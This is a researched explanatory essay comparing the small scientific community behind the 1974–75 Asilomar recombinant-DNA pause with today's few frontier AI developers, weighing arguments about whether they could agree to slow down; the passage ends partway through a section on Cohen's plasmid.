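# Whether the few developers of frontier AI resemble the small scientific community behind the Asilomar pause

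## What was the Asilomar pause, and why is it compared with frontier AI?

In July 1974, a committee of eleven American molecular biologists asked colleagues around the world to put off certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which is DNA made in a laboratory by joining pieces from different organisms. The committee knew of no accident but thought one was possible. Its request had no legal force, but scientists observed it. In February 1975, researchers from more than a dozen countries met at the Asilomar conference grounds in Pacific Grove, California, where they ended the pause and recommended safety rules for resuming the work.

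Since the Asilomar pause, breakthroughs including gene editing and artificial intelligence have led people to ask whether another "Asilomar moment" has come (Clark, 2025, *A Scientific Reckoning Returns*). One form of the comparison rests on how few groups can do the work. Only a handful of laboratories could do the disputed research in 1975, Clark writes, and the cost of training the most capable AI systems may have produced a similarly small group. On this view, AI developers could perhaps restrain themselves as the biologists did.

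### From a tumor virus to a moratorium

The story begins with Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, who was studying SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumors in hamsters. In December 1970 a graduate student in Berg's laboratory, Janet Mertz, set out to insert SV40 genes into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy along with their own, and to grow the result in *Escherichia coli*. That bacterium is a standard laboratory organism. It also lives in the human gut. Mertz described the plan at a summer course at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory on Long Island, and on June 28, 1971 Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object that a gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumor virus might spread among people. Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, quotes Pollack's later description of the situation as a "pre-Hiroshima condition". (Donald Fredrickson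 directed the National Institutes of Health, or NIH, the main American funder of biomedical research, when it issued the eventual rules.)

Accounts differ on what Berg intended. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says Berg never planned to put the hybrid DNA into bacteria. Yi's more detailed account in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (2025) explains the confusion by describing two projects in the laboratory. David Jackson, a postdoctoral researcher, wanted to carry bacterial genes into mammalian cells, while Mertz's project required growing SV40 genes in *E. coli*. Berg at first saw no real danger in either. Jackson joined the two kinds of DNA in a test tube in October 1971, but Berg suspended the work after consulting colleagues, and nobody in the laboratory put the hybrid into a living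 cell. Berg then organized a meeting on the hazards of tumor viruses, held at Asilomar in January 1973, but this is not the conference people usually mean by "Asilomar".

Meanwhile the technique became much easier. In 1972 Mertz and a Stanford colleague, Ronald Davis, showed that an enzyme called *Eco*RI cuts DNA leaving "sticky" ends, and that any two pieces cut this way readily join. Stanley Cohen of Stanford and Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco, used the enzyme to combine two plasmids that carried resistance to different antibiotics, and the combined plasmid multiplied in *E. coli*. Boyer reported the result in June 1973 at the Gordon Research Conference on Nucleic Acids, a small annual gathering of specialists. Most attendees voted to alert the National Academy of Sciences. The conference's two chairs, Singer and Soll (1973), warned in the resulting letter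 that "new kinds of viruses with biological activity of unpredictable nature" might arise, and asked for a committee to study the problem.

By October 1973 John Morrow, another of Berg's students, had grown frog DNA in bacteria with Cohen and Boyer. The bacteria also transcribed it into RNA, the first step in making a gene's product. Yi treats this experiment as a catalyst for the moratorium because it suggested that bacteria could copy genes from almost any source, including dangerous ones. By then the Academy had asked Berg to chair its committee. He brought six other scientists together at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology on April 17, 1974, and they decided to go beyond study and ask for a halt.

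### What the Berg letter asked for

The committee's letter appeared in the journal *Science* on July 26, 1974, with eleven signatures, among them those of Cohen, Boyer and James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure. Later summaries often describe it as a call to stop recombinant DNA research. The text is a good deal narrower. Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asked scientists to defer two types of experiment:

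- Type 1: building new self-copying plasmids that might give bacteria antibiotic resistance, or the ability to form toxins, where those strains lack such traits; or building plasmids with new combinations of resistance to clinically useful antibiotics, unless such combinations already exist in nature.
- Type 2: linking all or part of the DNA of cancer-causing viruses, or of other animal viruses, to self-copying DNA such as bacterial plasmids or the DNA of other viruses.

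Mertz's abandoned plan was a Type 2 experiment, while Morrow's frog experiment belonged to neither type. For work that joined animal DNA to the DNA of plasmids or of bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria), the signatories urged only that plans be "carefully weighed" and not undertaken lightly. They reasoned that many kinds of animal cells contain DNA sequences also found in certain tumor viruses, so a researcher might unknowingly copy something harmful. They placed no restriction on other work, such as moving *E. coli* genes into *E. coli*, which Berg later told Discover you could do "in your kitchen sink".

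The letter lists two types of deferred experiment, but some accounts count three, including Grace (2015), *The Asilomar Conference*, a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety organization. The accounts probably differ only in how they group the experiments. Berg also spoke of three in the *Discover* interview: adding genes for drug resistance, for toxins and for cancer. The letter puts the first two together under Type 1.

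The pause was to last until scientists had better evaluated the hazards or found adequate ways to prevent the new molecules from spreading. To that end, the committee asked the director of the NIH to set up an advisory body that would oversee research on the risks and write guidelines, and it called for an international meeting early the following year. The signatories acknowledged that they were acting on "potential rather than demonstrated risk", and that some worthwhile experiments would be postponed or might never take place.

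The moratorium appears to have been universally observed, as both Grace and the National Library of Medicine describe it. At least one researcher, Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama, went further than the signatories' closing appeal not to start such experiments. He pledged to stop Type 1 work already under way and sent hundreds of copies of a 16-page memorandum on the subject to molecular biologists around the world.

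### The conference and the rules

The Asilomar conference ran from February 24 to 27, 1975, and attendance was by invitation. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues counted 155 participants in *Report of the Organizing Committee of the Asilomar Conference*, with 83 from American institutions, 51 from institutions abroad and 21 from the press. David Baltimore, a virologist who had signed the letter, opened the meeting by telling participants that if they could not agree, they had nobody else to turn to.

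The participants struggled to agree. On the second day a working group on plasmids proposed elaborate restrictions, and Watson called for an end to the moratorium without them. Maxine Singer, who had co-written the 1973 letter, asked what had changed in six months. The British-based biologist Sydney Brenner promoted biological containment, in which researchers would use bacteria and plasmids too weak to survive outside the laboratory. On the third evening a panel of lawyers described the liability that scientists might face, and Fredrickson credits that session with strengthening the participants' resolve to finish the job themselves.

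On the last morning, Brenner proposed a motion that work should proceed with appropriate safeguards and that "the pause is over". It passed overwhelmingly. Only four or five people voted against the organizers' full statement, but two of them were Watson and Cohen, who had signed the letter that began the moratorium.

The final text, the *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules*, rests on the principle that the strength of containment should match the estimated risk, and it sets out four levels. Minimal-risk work needed little beyond laboratory coats, prompt disinfection and a ban on eating at the bench. High-risk work needed air locks, showers on leaving and treatment of the exhaust air, together with tested, weakened organisms. Participants agreed that, after the moratorium ended, scientists should still defer copying DNA from highly dangerous pathogens,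 copying toxin genes, and running experiments with more than 10 liters of culture where the product might do harm.

The day after the conference closed, a new NIH advisory committee adopted the conference's provisional statement as interim rules for federally supported laboratories. The NIH issued full guidelines on June 23, 1976. According to its announcement (NIH, 1976), they were stricter than the Asilomar recommendations and governed the agency's own laboratories and those of its grantees and contractors. For these laboratories, restrictions that began as a voluntary request had become a condition of funding. The agency expected other laboratories to adopt the guidelines too, but the first version applied only to NIH-supported research (Congressional Research Service, 1982).

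### Training a frontier model

A modern AI model consists mostly of a very large collection of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a computer combines with an input, such as a question, to calculate an output. Training is the process of finding useful values for those numbers. For a language model, developers start with random values and run through an enormous body of text. At each step, the computer uses the model to predict the next token (a word or fragment of a word), measures the error, works out how a small change in each parameter would have reduced it, and adjusts them all slightly. After trillions of tokens, the predictions are good enough to support conversation, programming and much else. Developers then train the model further on examples of good answers and on tasks where a scoring system rewards success.

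A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached so far, and a frontier lab is an organization that trains such models. A model can therefore lose its frontier status without changing, when others surpass it. Training a frontier model takes skilled researchers, a great deal of data and, above all, large numbers of specialized chips that run together for weeks or months. The cost of those chips is the main reason to think there might be few frontier labs.

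Training compute measures the amount of calculation involved: the total number of arithmetic operations used to train the model, usually written as a power of ten. For the main, text-predicting stage of training, engineers estimate it with a simple rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

The 6 stands for roughly two operations per parameter to make each prediction and four to work out the adjustments. Training a model with 100 billion parameters (10^11) on 10 trillion tokens (10^13) would therefore take about 6 × 10^24 operations. This figure measures the amount of computation, and a high one does not guarantee a capable model. Better methods can reach the same capability with fewer operations (a gain in algorithmic efficiency), and cheaper chips can lower the price of each operation. Either change can let more developers reach a given capability.

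When training ends, the developer has a file containing the model's weights and must decide who may have it. Many companies keep the file on their own computers and sell access to the model over the internet, which lets them watch for misuse, add restrictions or withdraw the service. Others release the weights, creating an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify without repeating the original training. The developer may still keep the training data and methods secret, but it cannot recall the copies. Running a large model takes powerful hardware, but further training to change its behavior or remove its safeguards usually costs far less than building it did.

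### Four claims inside the comparison

Gene splicing is also compared with AI for reasons other than the small number of people involved. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, written for the RAND Corporation, a policy research organization, Vermeer (2024) notes that some people have called for moratoriums on certain kinds of AI research, much as biologists did for their own experiments. But Vermeer thinks the governance of genetic engineering may be the best model for AI that is both widely accessible and dangerous. For AI that needs substantial resources and physical equipment that governments can monitor, Vermeer looks to nuclear technology. The argument from a small community is almost the opposite, since it treats the expense of frontier AI as a reason to hope that developers could agree to pause. It combines four claims, each of which could be false while the others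 are true.

1. The recombinant DNA researchers of 1974 were a small and close-knit group. Testing this means counting the people and laboratories able to do the deferred experiments, and tracing who had trained, worked or shared materials with whom. The guest list at Asilomar cannot settle it, because the organizers chose the guests.

2. The group's size helped the pause hold. Full compliance is not enough to show this. The request was narrow and the wait was short, and most of the researchers depended on one public funder, so a larger field might have complied as well.

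3. Today's frontier developers are similarly few and similarly connected. The count depends on where one draws the line, whether at an amount of training compute or at a level of capability. The connections need separate evidence, since a handful of companies can know one another well and still be bitter rivals.

4. They will stay few for long enough that restraint matters. Open-weight releases, more efficient training and foreign competitors, above all in China, could each enlarge the group. How long is long enough depends on the purpose. The biologists needed about seven months, to reach a meeting they had already called for. An effort at pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast frontier capabilities advance without necessarily stopping, might have to last for years.

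The comparison with Asilomar depends on the second claim. If the field's small size did little to make the moratorium hold, Asilomar gives no reason for optimism about a small AI industry, though having few rivals might still help for other reasons. Money could matter more than the number of developers. Cobb (2025), in *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*, argues that the time to debate a technology is before it becomes a commercial reality, and that for AI this time has passed. Yet there was already some commercial interest in gene splicing in 1975. Stanford and the University of California had sought a patent on the basic technique, and Cobb thinks that if this had been widely known at Asilomar, the scientists' attempt to regulate themselves would have looked like a way of getting rich.

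## Who thinks AI has such a small community again, and who disagrees?

Writers who compare frontier AI to the Asilomar pause mostly agree that there were few recombinant DNA researchers in 1974, but they draw different lessons from this. Some think AI also has a small core of developers, and that only they would need to agree. Others think AI has too many developers, in too many countries, with too much to gain, for such an agreement to work. A third group, mostly scholars of science and democracy, worries less about whether a small group could agree than about letting it decide for everyone else. The table shows how these positions relate to the four claims in the comparison.

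| Claim | Only the frontier labs need to agree | The field is too large and competitive | A small group should not decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA researchers were few and close-knit | Yes | Yes | Yes, and this was a fault |
| Their small number helped the pause hold | Yes, as one cause of several | Yes | Not in dispute |
| Frontier developers are similarly few and connected | Few, at least | No | Power is concentrated, at least |
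| They will stay few for long enough | Assumed | No | No position |

### Counting only the frontier labs

Jia Yuan Loke reached the first position by studying how scientists and companies had tried to govern themselves in the past. Loke did the work during a summer fellowship at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Loke defines self-governance as private actors coordinating on issues not obviously related to profit, with minimal involvement from governments or standards bodies.

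Internet searches, a skim of the literature and questions to colleagues produced 20 candidates. Loke spent an hour or two on each and gave it 5 (high), 3 (moderate) or 1 (low) on three criteria: whether private actors led the effort, whether it concerned a technology, and whether it dealt with harm to third parties. The first two counted double:

score = (2 × private actors + 2 × technology + harm to third parties) ÷ 5

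Seven cases looked somewhat similar to AI development. Loke dropped one, the making of an American aviation law, for lack of information. Of the remaining six, Loke judged two the most successful: the Asilomar conference, and the campaign of 1939–1940 in which Leo Szilard and other physicists tried to keep nuclear research from reaching Germany. The others involved biology journals, synthetic biologists, manufacturers of synthetic DNA, and nanotechnology. Five factors seemed to make such efforts more likely:

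- People could see the risk. The approach of war made a German bomb easy to imagine, and experiments by Berg and others did something similar for gene splicing. Nanotechnology had no comparable event, and self-governance there failed.
- Governments looked ready to step in. Many at Asilomar wanted to forestall regulation by outsiders, though Szilard faced no such threat.
- The field was small. Szilard could approach many of the leading physicists personally, and four companies controlled 80 percent of the market for synthetic DNA.
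- Gatekeepers helped. Journals held back sensitive physics papers, and large drug companies pressed DNA manufacturers to screen their orders and customers.
- Respected scientists lent support. Szilard's campaign turned partly on Enrico Fermi's reluctant decision to suppress a new measurement on carbon.

Loke is frank about the limits of all this. The ratings were quick and subjective, the cases were few, and many came from biotechnology. Loke found it hard to separate the factors or to say how much each mattered. The most successful efforts had nearly all of them, so the study cannot show that a small field would be enough without the rest. (For the Asilomar case in particular, Grace had already published a much longer treatment.)

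Loke then applies the size factor to AI. The AI community, broadly defined, is plausibly big enough to make self-governance much harder. But the relevant community might be only the groups trying to build artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities), and in that case Loke thinks the prospects for self-governance are more promising. In the study, Loke does not elaborate on this point or count the groups.

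The step is brief but fairly persuasive. An engineer who adapts existing models for a hospital or a bank has no frontier training run to postpone, so a pause doesn't require that engineer's consent. The Berg letter similarly had a narrow audience, since most biologists had nothing to give up. If the danger comes only from the most capable systems, the number of people working in AI matters no more than the number of biologists did in 1974.

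The DNA manufacturers, one of Loke's six cases, may be a better guide to AI than Asilomar. They were commercial rivals in a concentrated market but still agreed on screening standards. However, screening costs little compared with giving up a lead in a race for an enormous market. Loke had meant to score each case on "conflicting interests", meaning whether the parties faced different costs and wanted different outcomes, but could not find enough information in the time available. This criterion may matter most for the frontier labs.

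Some writers narrow the community by country instead. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) notes that most frontier development happens in the United States, which a short domestic pause could take advantage of. The heads of the labs have also begun to talk as if an agreement among a few companies would matter. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that the leading labs set common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with help from the American and other democratic governments. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk also said that development should slow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Amodei's plan also calls for regulation and for coordination with authoritarian governments, which he expects to be difficult.

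### A field too large and too competitive

The astronomer Martin Rees argued the opposing view well before the current AI boom. In *Our Final Hour*, Rees looked back at the restraint of the 1970s and judged that "a voluntary consensus would be far harder to achieve today", because the scientific community had become far larger and commercial pressure had intensified competition. A field can shrink to a handful of companies and still become more competitive, in which case the narrowing Loke describes removes the obstacle of size but not that of competition.

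Josh Thorsteinson, who has researched the Asilomar pause and helped to start a university group on AI safety, applies the argument to AI directly. Thorsteinson thinks a voluntary moratorium may be worth trying but doubts it would work, and gives five differences from the 1970s:

1. The molecular biologists were a small community concentrated mostly in the United States, while AI researchers are numerous and spread around the world.
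2. The earlier pause was effective in the West but did not stop DNA splicing in the Soviet Union's secret biological weapons program.
3. The biologists gave up only a few months and expected to resume after the conference. An effective AI pause would ideally last much longer, probably with no fixed end.
4. Someone has already asked for an AI pause, and the developers ignored the request.
5. The incentives to build transformative AI are far greater than the incentives for recombinant DNA research ever were.

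Only the first item concerns numbers. It counts researchers, whereas Loke would count frontier labs, so Loke's argument directly challenges it. The other four would hold even if there were only three labs in the world. The Soviet example complicates any description of the moratorium as universal. Five Soviet scientists attended Asilomar and joined the consensus, and their delegation declared that "a world partitioned politically could nevertheless hold an undivided scientific community", a remark Vermeer takes from Fredrickson's history. If Thorsteinson is right about the weapons program, scientists working in secret continued the research while the open scientific community kept its promise.

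The ignored request in Thorsteinson's fourth item came from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on dangers from advanced technology. In March 2023 it published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training systems more powerful than GPT-4, which OpenAI had just released. More than 30,000 people signed. Vermeer notes that even many of the people who wrote or signed it promptly ignored it. This is weaker evidence about small groups than it looks, because an open letter signed by tens of thousands of people is very different from eleven specialists asking their own colleagues to put off experiments that the eleven wanted to do themselves.

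Recent writers have put the case in the language of game theory. Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, lists five conditions that together produce what Dasdan calls a structural tragedy:

- several independent actors;
- a choice that imposes costs on others;
- a higher payoff from defecting, whatever the others do;
- an outcome worse for everyone than if all had cooperated;
- no easy way to enforce an agreement.

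Dasdan finds all five in AI development. Drawing on the economist Thomas Schelling, Dasdan argues that having more developers makes things worse, because as a group grows, each member's restraint achieves less while the temptation to defect stays the same. Dasdan also thinks AI is in a worse position than nuclear, biological and chemical weapons were when states managed to control them, partly because the barriers to entry are low. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion without relying on the number of developers. It argues that voluntary measures will not suffice because the economic and political incentives to defect from non-binding agreements are too strong, and it presents their value mainly as a step toward binding ones.

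The first camp denies that barriers to entry are low. Anyone with a modest budget can build something with AI, but that does not show how many organizations can train a frontier model. Dasdan's argument from numbers depends on how many can, while the argument from incentives does not.

### Barriers to entry in four technologies

Vermeer's comparison of AI with earlier technologies bears on this dispute, because it separates the cost of entering a field from the other features that affect how well anyone can govern it. Vermeer rates four technologies as follows, judging genetic engineering by the policies of the Asilomar period:

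| | Nuclear technology | Internet | Encryption products | Genetic engineering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security or safety risks | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Both civilian and military uses | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| High barriers to compete | Yes | Decreasing over time | No | No |
| Physical assets that someone can control | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

The "No" for barriers in the last column is a problem for the usual form of the analogy. If entering the field was cheap, the recombinant DNA researchers were few because the technique was new, and other laboratories could learn it. The frontier labs are supposed to be few because training costs so much. A group that is small because its methods are new will grow as the knowledge spreads, but one protected by cost may stay small for as long as the cost stays high. On this point, AI might be the more favorable case. This difference also means that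 Asilomar offers no example of developers restraining themselves with an expensive technology.

Vermeer thinks the biologists' small number mattered, but always in combination with other factors. The "relatively small community" shared norms and broadly agreed that the risks were meaningful, even where its members disagreed about the remedy. They also limited the discussion to technical questions of safety, on which they could agree. AI developers had no such consensus when Vermeer wrote in 2024, and Vermeer concluded that a moratorium was unlikely to succeed without it.

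A later episode in biology gives some support to the idea that a community's size matters. After the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9 appeared, scientists called for a moratorium on changing the DNA of human embryos in ways that descendants would inherit. In 2018 a Chinese scientist announced the birth of babies from edited embryos. Other researchers had known of the work and had not stopped it. When some scientists then proposed a global moratorium on all clinical use, many leading colleagues called it unnecessary and unhelpful. Vermeer observes that this debate involved more stakeholders and larger commercial interests than the one in the 1970s. But it also involved ethical questions that safety measures such as air locks and weakened bacteria could not settle, and that difference might alone explain why scientists failed to reach consensus. The success of one generation of biologists did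 not carry over to the next, but the episode does not isolate the effect of the community's size.

Vermeer acknowledged that the outlook for an AI pause might change if a serious risk appeared and people agreed on the need to address it. The statements of September 2026 partly meet that condition, at least among the heads of several labs, who agree that the pace is dangerous. It remains unclear whether they could agree on a limit and trust one another to keep it.

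### When rivals agree and keep racing

The statements of 2026 make it hard to keep arguing that the leading developers see no reason to slow down. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks for tools that would make a deliberate slowdown possible. In December the newspaper columnist Dobie (2026), in *AI race needs human judgment and restraint*, remarked that people who pose a threat rarely ask others to stop them.

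National Public Radio asked in October whether AI leaders could follow the gene-splicing scientists' example. Fountain (2026), in *Gene editing scientists slowed down for safety*, describes the obstacle as a collective action problem in which no one wants to slow down unless everyone does. Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, likewise thinks the industry's competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely. Both obstacles can exist in a small industry, because two companies are enough to produce a race.

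But the kind of race matters a great deal. The political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, think the prisoner's dilemma is the wrong model. In that game, each player does best by defecting no matter what the others do, which is Dasdan's third condition. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) compares AI development to a stag hunt, a game named after a parable of Jean-Jacques Rousseau's. Hunters can bring down a stag only if all of them hold their positions. If any one of them leaves to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, the stag escapes. Each hunter prefers a share of the stag and goes after the hare only on losing confidence in the others.

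If this model is right, the labs need good evidence that their rivals are holding back more than they need coercion. That should encourage people who are counting on the small number of labs, since a few are easier to monitor than hundreds. But Landemore and Tang do not conclude that the labs should settle the matter among themselves. They see a second stag hunt between the US and Chinese governments, whose race gives the labs their best excuse for not slowing down. They also doubt that evaluators hired by the labs, using thresholds the labs wrote, could reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. They would instead have a citizens' assembly act as witness, independent of the labs and national governments and representing the diversity of humanity.

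Whether the stag hunt is the right model depends on what the players want. A company that expects a decisive and lasting advantage from getting there first may prefer racing to a shared slowdown. Landemore and Tang answer that a temporary lead that might ruin everyone, including the leader, is worth less than a shared slowdown, but the model fits only if the labs believe this too.

### Who decides which risks count?

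The worry behind Landemore and Tang's assembly is much older than frontier AI. Clark reports that the historian Luis Campos, lead organizer of the fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar in 2025, described three competing memories of the original conference. Some people remember it as a model of responsible self-government, some as a needless disruption of good science, and others as an elitist and exclusionary event. People in the third camp may accept everything the first camp says about the advantages of a small group, and object for that very reason.

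J. Benjamin Hurlbut, a scholar of science and democracy, has pressed the objection for years. In *Taking responsibility* (2025), an article for the anniversary, he argues that Asilomar's real legacy is its approach to self-regulation, not the particular rules it produced. He thinks self-regulation may win scientists autonomy and the public's acquiescence for a while, but that in the long run it has bred "reactive distrust" rather than the public trust that Asilomar's admirers say it secures. In earlier work, he argued that this model gets democracy wrong because technologies should follow from a shared view of the public good, not only from the views of those who stand to profit.

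*Getting democracy wrong* (Blue and Hogan, 2024) takes its title from that argument and extends it to AI. Blue and Hogan reason that experts who meet to discuss a technology's dangers will discuss the ones they understand, which at Asilomar were matters of laboratory safety. Berg later attributed the meeting's success to its focus on plausible risks that technical experts could feasibly address. The drawback of that focus, Blue and Hogan argue, was that the experts had defined the question before anyone else joined the discussion.

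Some of the scientists later came to share part of this view. In 2000 the lawyer and medical ethicist Alexander Capron organized a meeting, attended by many of the original organizers, to discuss whether the Asilomar model was still useful. Participants concluded that it was no longer appropriate in its old form. Opinion on biotechnology had polarized, assurances of safety had not satisfied the public in the dispute over genetically modified food, and commercial interests had given scientists conflicts of interest. Berg went further in 2008 and warned that once corporate scientists dominate a field, "it will simply be too late". Corporate scientists have dominated frontier AI for some time, so by Berg's standard it is already too late.

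Blue and Hogan mainly criticize a later gathering. In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute invited AI researchers, entrepreneurs and others to the same conference grounds, where they produced 23 voluntary principles for AI. Blue and Hogan object that the organizers turned attention toward superhuman AI in the distant future and away from harms that researchers had already documented, such as surveillance, discrimination and the concentration of corporate power. They also point out that prominent critics of the industry, including Timnit Gebru and Emily Bender, were absent, and that many of those involved had money at stake.

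Blue and Hogan's treatment of highly capable AI as doomsday speculation has aged badly, since the people closest to the technology now describe the danger as near. But the complaint about who draws up the list of risks does not depend on which risks turn out to be real, and it fits the present arrangements rather well. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that under their voluntary commitments, the frontier labs define safety, test themselves against their own definition, and interpret the results. No institution can compel a lab to delay or withdraw a system, and people affected by a lab's decisions have no practical way to contest them. An agreement among the labs to slow down would not change this by itself, and could leave the same few companies setting the pace and deciding whom it should benefit.

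Defenders of small groups can answer with the warning the lawyers gave at Asilomar in 1975, that if the scientists did not take the lead, less well-informed people would step in. Capron recalled the warning in an anniversary report by Michigan Public (2025), and added that these outsiders would not have been "as solicitous to the scientists' enthusiasm for the field". The point about expertise is a serious argument, because few people can judge whether a weakened strain of bacteria can survive in a gut, or whether a test of an AI system measures what it is supposed to measure. The point about being solicitous to the scientists' enthusiasm is more or less what Hurlbut is complaining about.

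A small group can also act quickly. The biologists went from a published request to a set of recommendations in seven months, and a world assembly would probably need longer than that just to agree on its membership. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as proof that high-risk research can go ahead under careful controls, noting that decades of work followed without one documented public health incident. That record is reassuring about the research, but it is less clear what it proves about the people who wrote the rules, since the record would have been the same if the experiments had never been very dangerous.

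In 1976, residents of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held their own debate about recombinant DNA at City Hall. Michael John Gorman, who directs the MIT Museum, has called it a forgotten blueprint for governing AI (MIT STS Program, 2026, *Michael John Gorman Publishes Op-Ed in the Observer*). By the time of the debate, however, the moratorium had been over for more than a year, and the scientists had already framed the issue as one of containment.

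## How small was the recombinant DNA community, and did its size make the pause hold?

By the summer of 1974 only a few laboratories had copied foreign genes in bacteria, but many more could soon have learned the method. The size of the community therefore depends on whether one counts only the people who had done such experiments or also those who soon could have. It is harder to judge whether the community's size helped the moratorium hold, because nearly every other condition in 1974 also favored restraint.

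### Counting the laboratories

Four of the eleven signers of the Berg letter worked at Stanford: Berg, Cohen, Davis and David Hogness, a biochemist who studied fruit fly genes. Boyer worked nearby in San Francisco. Berg's committee was at first mostly tumor virus experts, Cohen recalls in *DNA cloning* (2013), and it added him, Boyer, Davis and Hogness when the discussion widened to new combinations of antibiotic resistance.

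These four latecomers had made the technique work. As evidence that it did, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* cites papers from Cohen's and Boyer's laboratories and unpublished results from Hogness, Davis and Boyer. The leading figures behind the successful experiments had therefore all agreed to the moratorium before anyone announced it. Such early agreement greatly helps a voluntary pause, and it is possible only in a very small group.

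A few other laboratories were close behind. The letter mentions "several groups" planning to join DNA from viruses, animals and bacteria. Cohen's list of papers from the second half of 1974 includes work by Donald Helinski's group in San Diego and by Noreen and Kenneth Murray in Edinburgh. On this evidence, probably fewer than a dozen laboratories had used the method when the moratorium began, which agrees with Clark's estimate of a handful.

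But a laboratory did not need experience to start. Cohen writes that virtually any laboratory with modest skills in genetics and biochemistry could follow the procedure. Berg made the same point when Grace interviewed him for her study. His own earlier method had required so many enzymes, and so much skill in using them, that he expected very few people to adopt it. A year later, he said, joining DNA "could literally be a high school science experiment", with every ingredient for sale. Berg probably dates this a little too early, since researchers in early 1974 still had to ask Cohen for a suitable plasmid, but joining DNA was clearly getting easier.

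The pool of potential entrants was large. Fredrickson describes molecular biology as a booming field, expanded by the growth of NIH spending after the Second World War and attractive to the best graduate students of the time. Most of its members worked in the United States, in laboratories from Boston to southern California, but half a dozen British laboratories were highly productive, and Paris and Heidelberg were also centers. Fredrickson's figure of about 150 molecular biologists at the Asilomar conference is a little high, because the organizers' count included the journalists and a few lawyers. Nearly two in five participants, excluding journalists, came from abroad.

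Many of the newcomers knew little about handling microbes. In *Asilomar Conference on Laboratory Precautions When Conducting Recombinant DNA Research*, Peterson (2010) quotes the microbiologist Norton Zinder, another signatory, who recalled that most early participants had trained in biochemistry or molecular biology and did not know the usual precautions against infecting themselves. Berg told Grace that experienced microbiologists were horrified to see students pour gallons of live culture down the drain.

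The leading scientists paused partly because they expected this influx to enlarge their small community. Sheldon Krimsky, whose social history of the controversy Grace draws on heavily, found that they became more worried once they lost their "virtual monopoly" on transplanting genes and people without exceptional skill could do it too.

### Who knew whom

The members of this small group were closely connected. Cohen's laboratory was down the hallway from Berg's, according to Yi, and both depended on Boyer for the enzyme *Eco*RI. Boyer told Gitschier in *Wonderful Life* that Berg had telephoned to ask for some. Boyer said "Sure", and Berg's laboratory received enough "to last a lifetime". This supply made Mertz and Davis's discovery about sticky ends possible, and Berg told Boyer about it while Boyer's team was still working out the sequence at the cut. Boyer also sent the enzyme to a laboratory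 at the NIH.

Boyer and Cohen began their partnership at a conference on plasmids in Honolulu in November 1972. Cohen, one of the organizers, had added Boyer to the program by telephone a few weeks earlier. During a walk, they realized that Boyer's enzyme could be combined with Cohen's method of putting plasmids into bacteria. They sketched the experiment on napkins in a delicatessen, where two other plasmid researchers, Stanley Falkow and Charles Brinton, sat with them. Once the work started, Cohen's technician Annie Chang, who lived in San Francisco, carried samples between the two laboratories on her commute.

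Scientists also passed warnings through the same friendships. In 1970 Berg had dinner at Maxine Singer's home with Leon Kass, who was about to publish a widely read article on the social consequences of the new biology. Berg and Kass later wrote to each other about the conversation. After Pollack's telephone call in 1971, Berg stayed up all night at Cold Spring Harbor discussing the SV40 experiment with Baltimore, who believed he had advised Berg against it. Before the Asilomar conference, the chairs of two working groups wrote to networks of colleagues to ask what risks they could imagine.

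Scientists also met in more formal settings. About 100 from around the United States attended the January 1973 meeting on tumor viruses. The National Science Foundation, another federal funder, had an informal steering committee on human cell biology that included several Stanford professors and met fairly regularly, usually in Washington. Fredrickson calls it a clearinghouse for the ideas of some of the field's leaders.

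Shared funding connected scientists who never met. Baltimore told Grace that the NIH supplied more than 90 percent of research funds at the time. It also funded laboratories in Europe, including those of François Jacob and Jacques Monod in Paris, although the leading British laboratories relied mainly on Britain's Medical Research Council. The NIH awarded grants on the advice of other scientists, so anyone who offended respected colleagues might later have a proposal reviewed by them.

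Close ties did not always encourage caution, because members of a small community can also punish a colleague for holding back. Andrew Lewis, a virologist at one of the NIH's institutes, had hybrids of SV40 and a human respiratory virus. Peterson explains that scientific courtesy required Lewis to share them after publication, but he wanted to send them only to people who understood the danger and had proper ventilation and containment. During a coffee break at a workshop, Watson confronted Lewis and accused him of conspiring to keep the viruses at the NIH. According to Krimsky's account, which Grace reproduces, Watson threatened to complain to the NIH's director, to *Science* and to Congress. Lewis's superiors eventually supported limits on distribution.

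### The conditions on Cohen's plasmid

The clearest case of self-restraint within the group began before the Berg letter and depended on a plasmid, or ring of DNA, called pSC101. The enzyme *Eco*RI cuts pSC101 in only one place, so a researcher can open it, insert a foreign gene and close it again without destroying its ability to copy itself. The plasmid also carries resistance to the antibiotic tetracycline, so growing the bacteria with tetracycline kills the cells without the plasmid.

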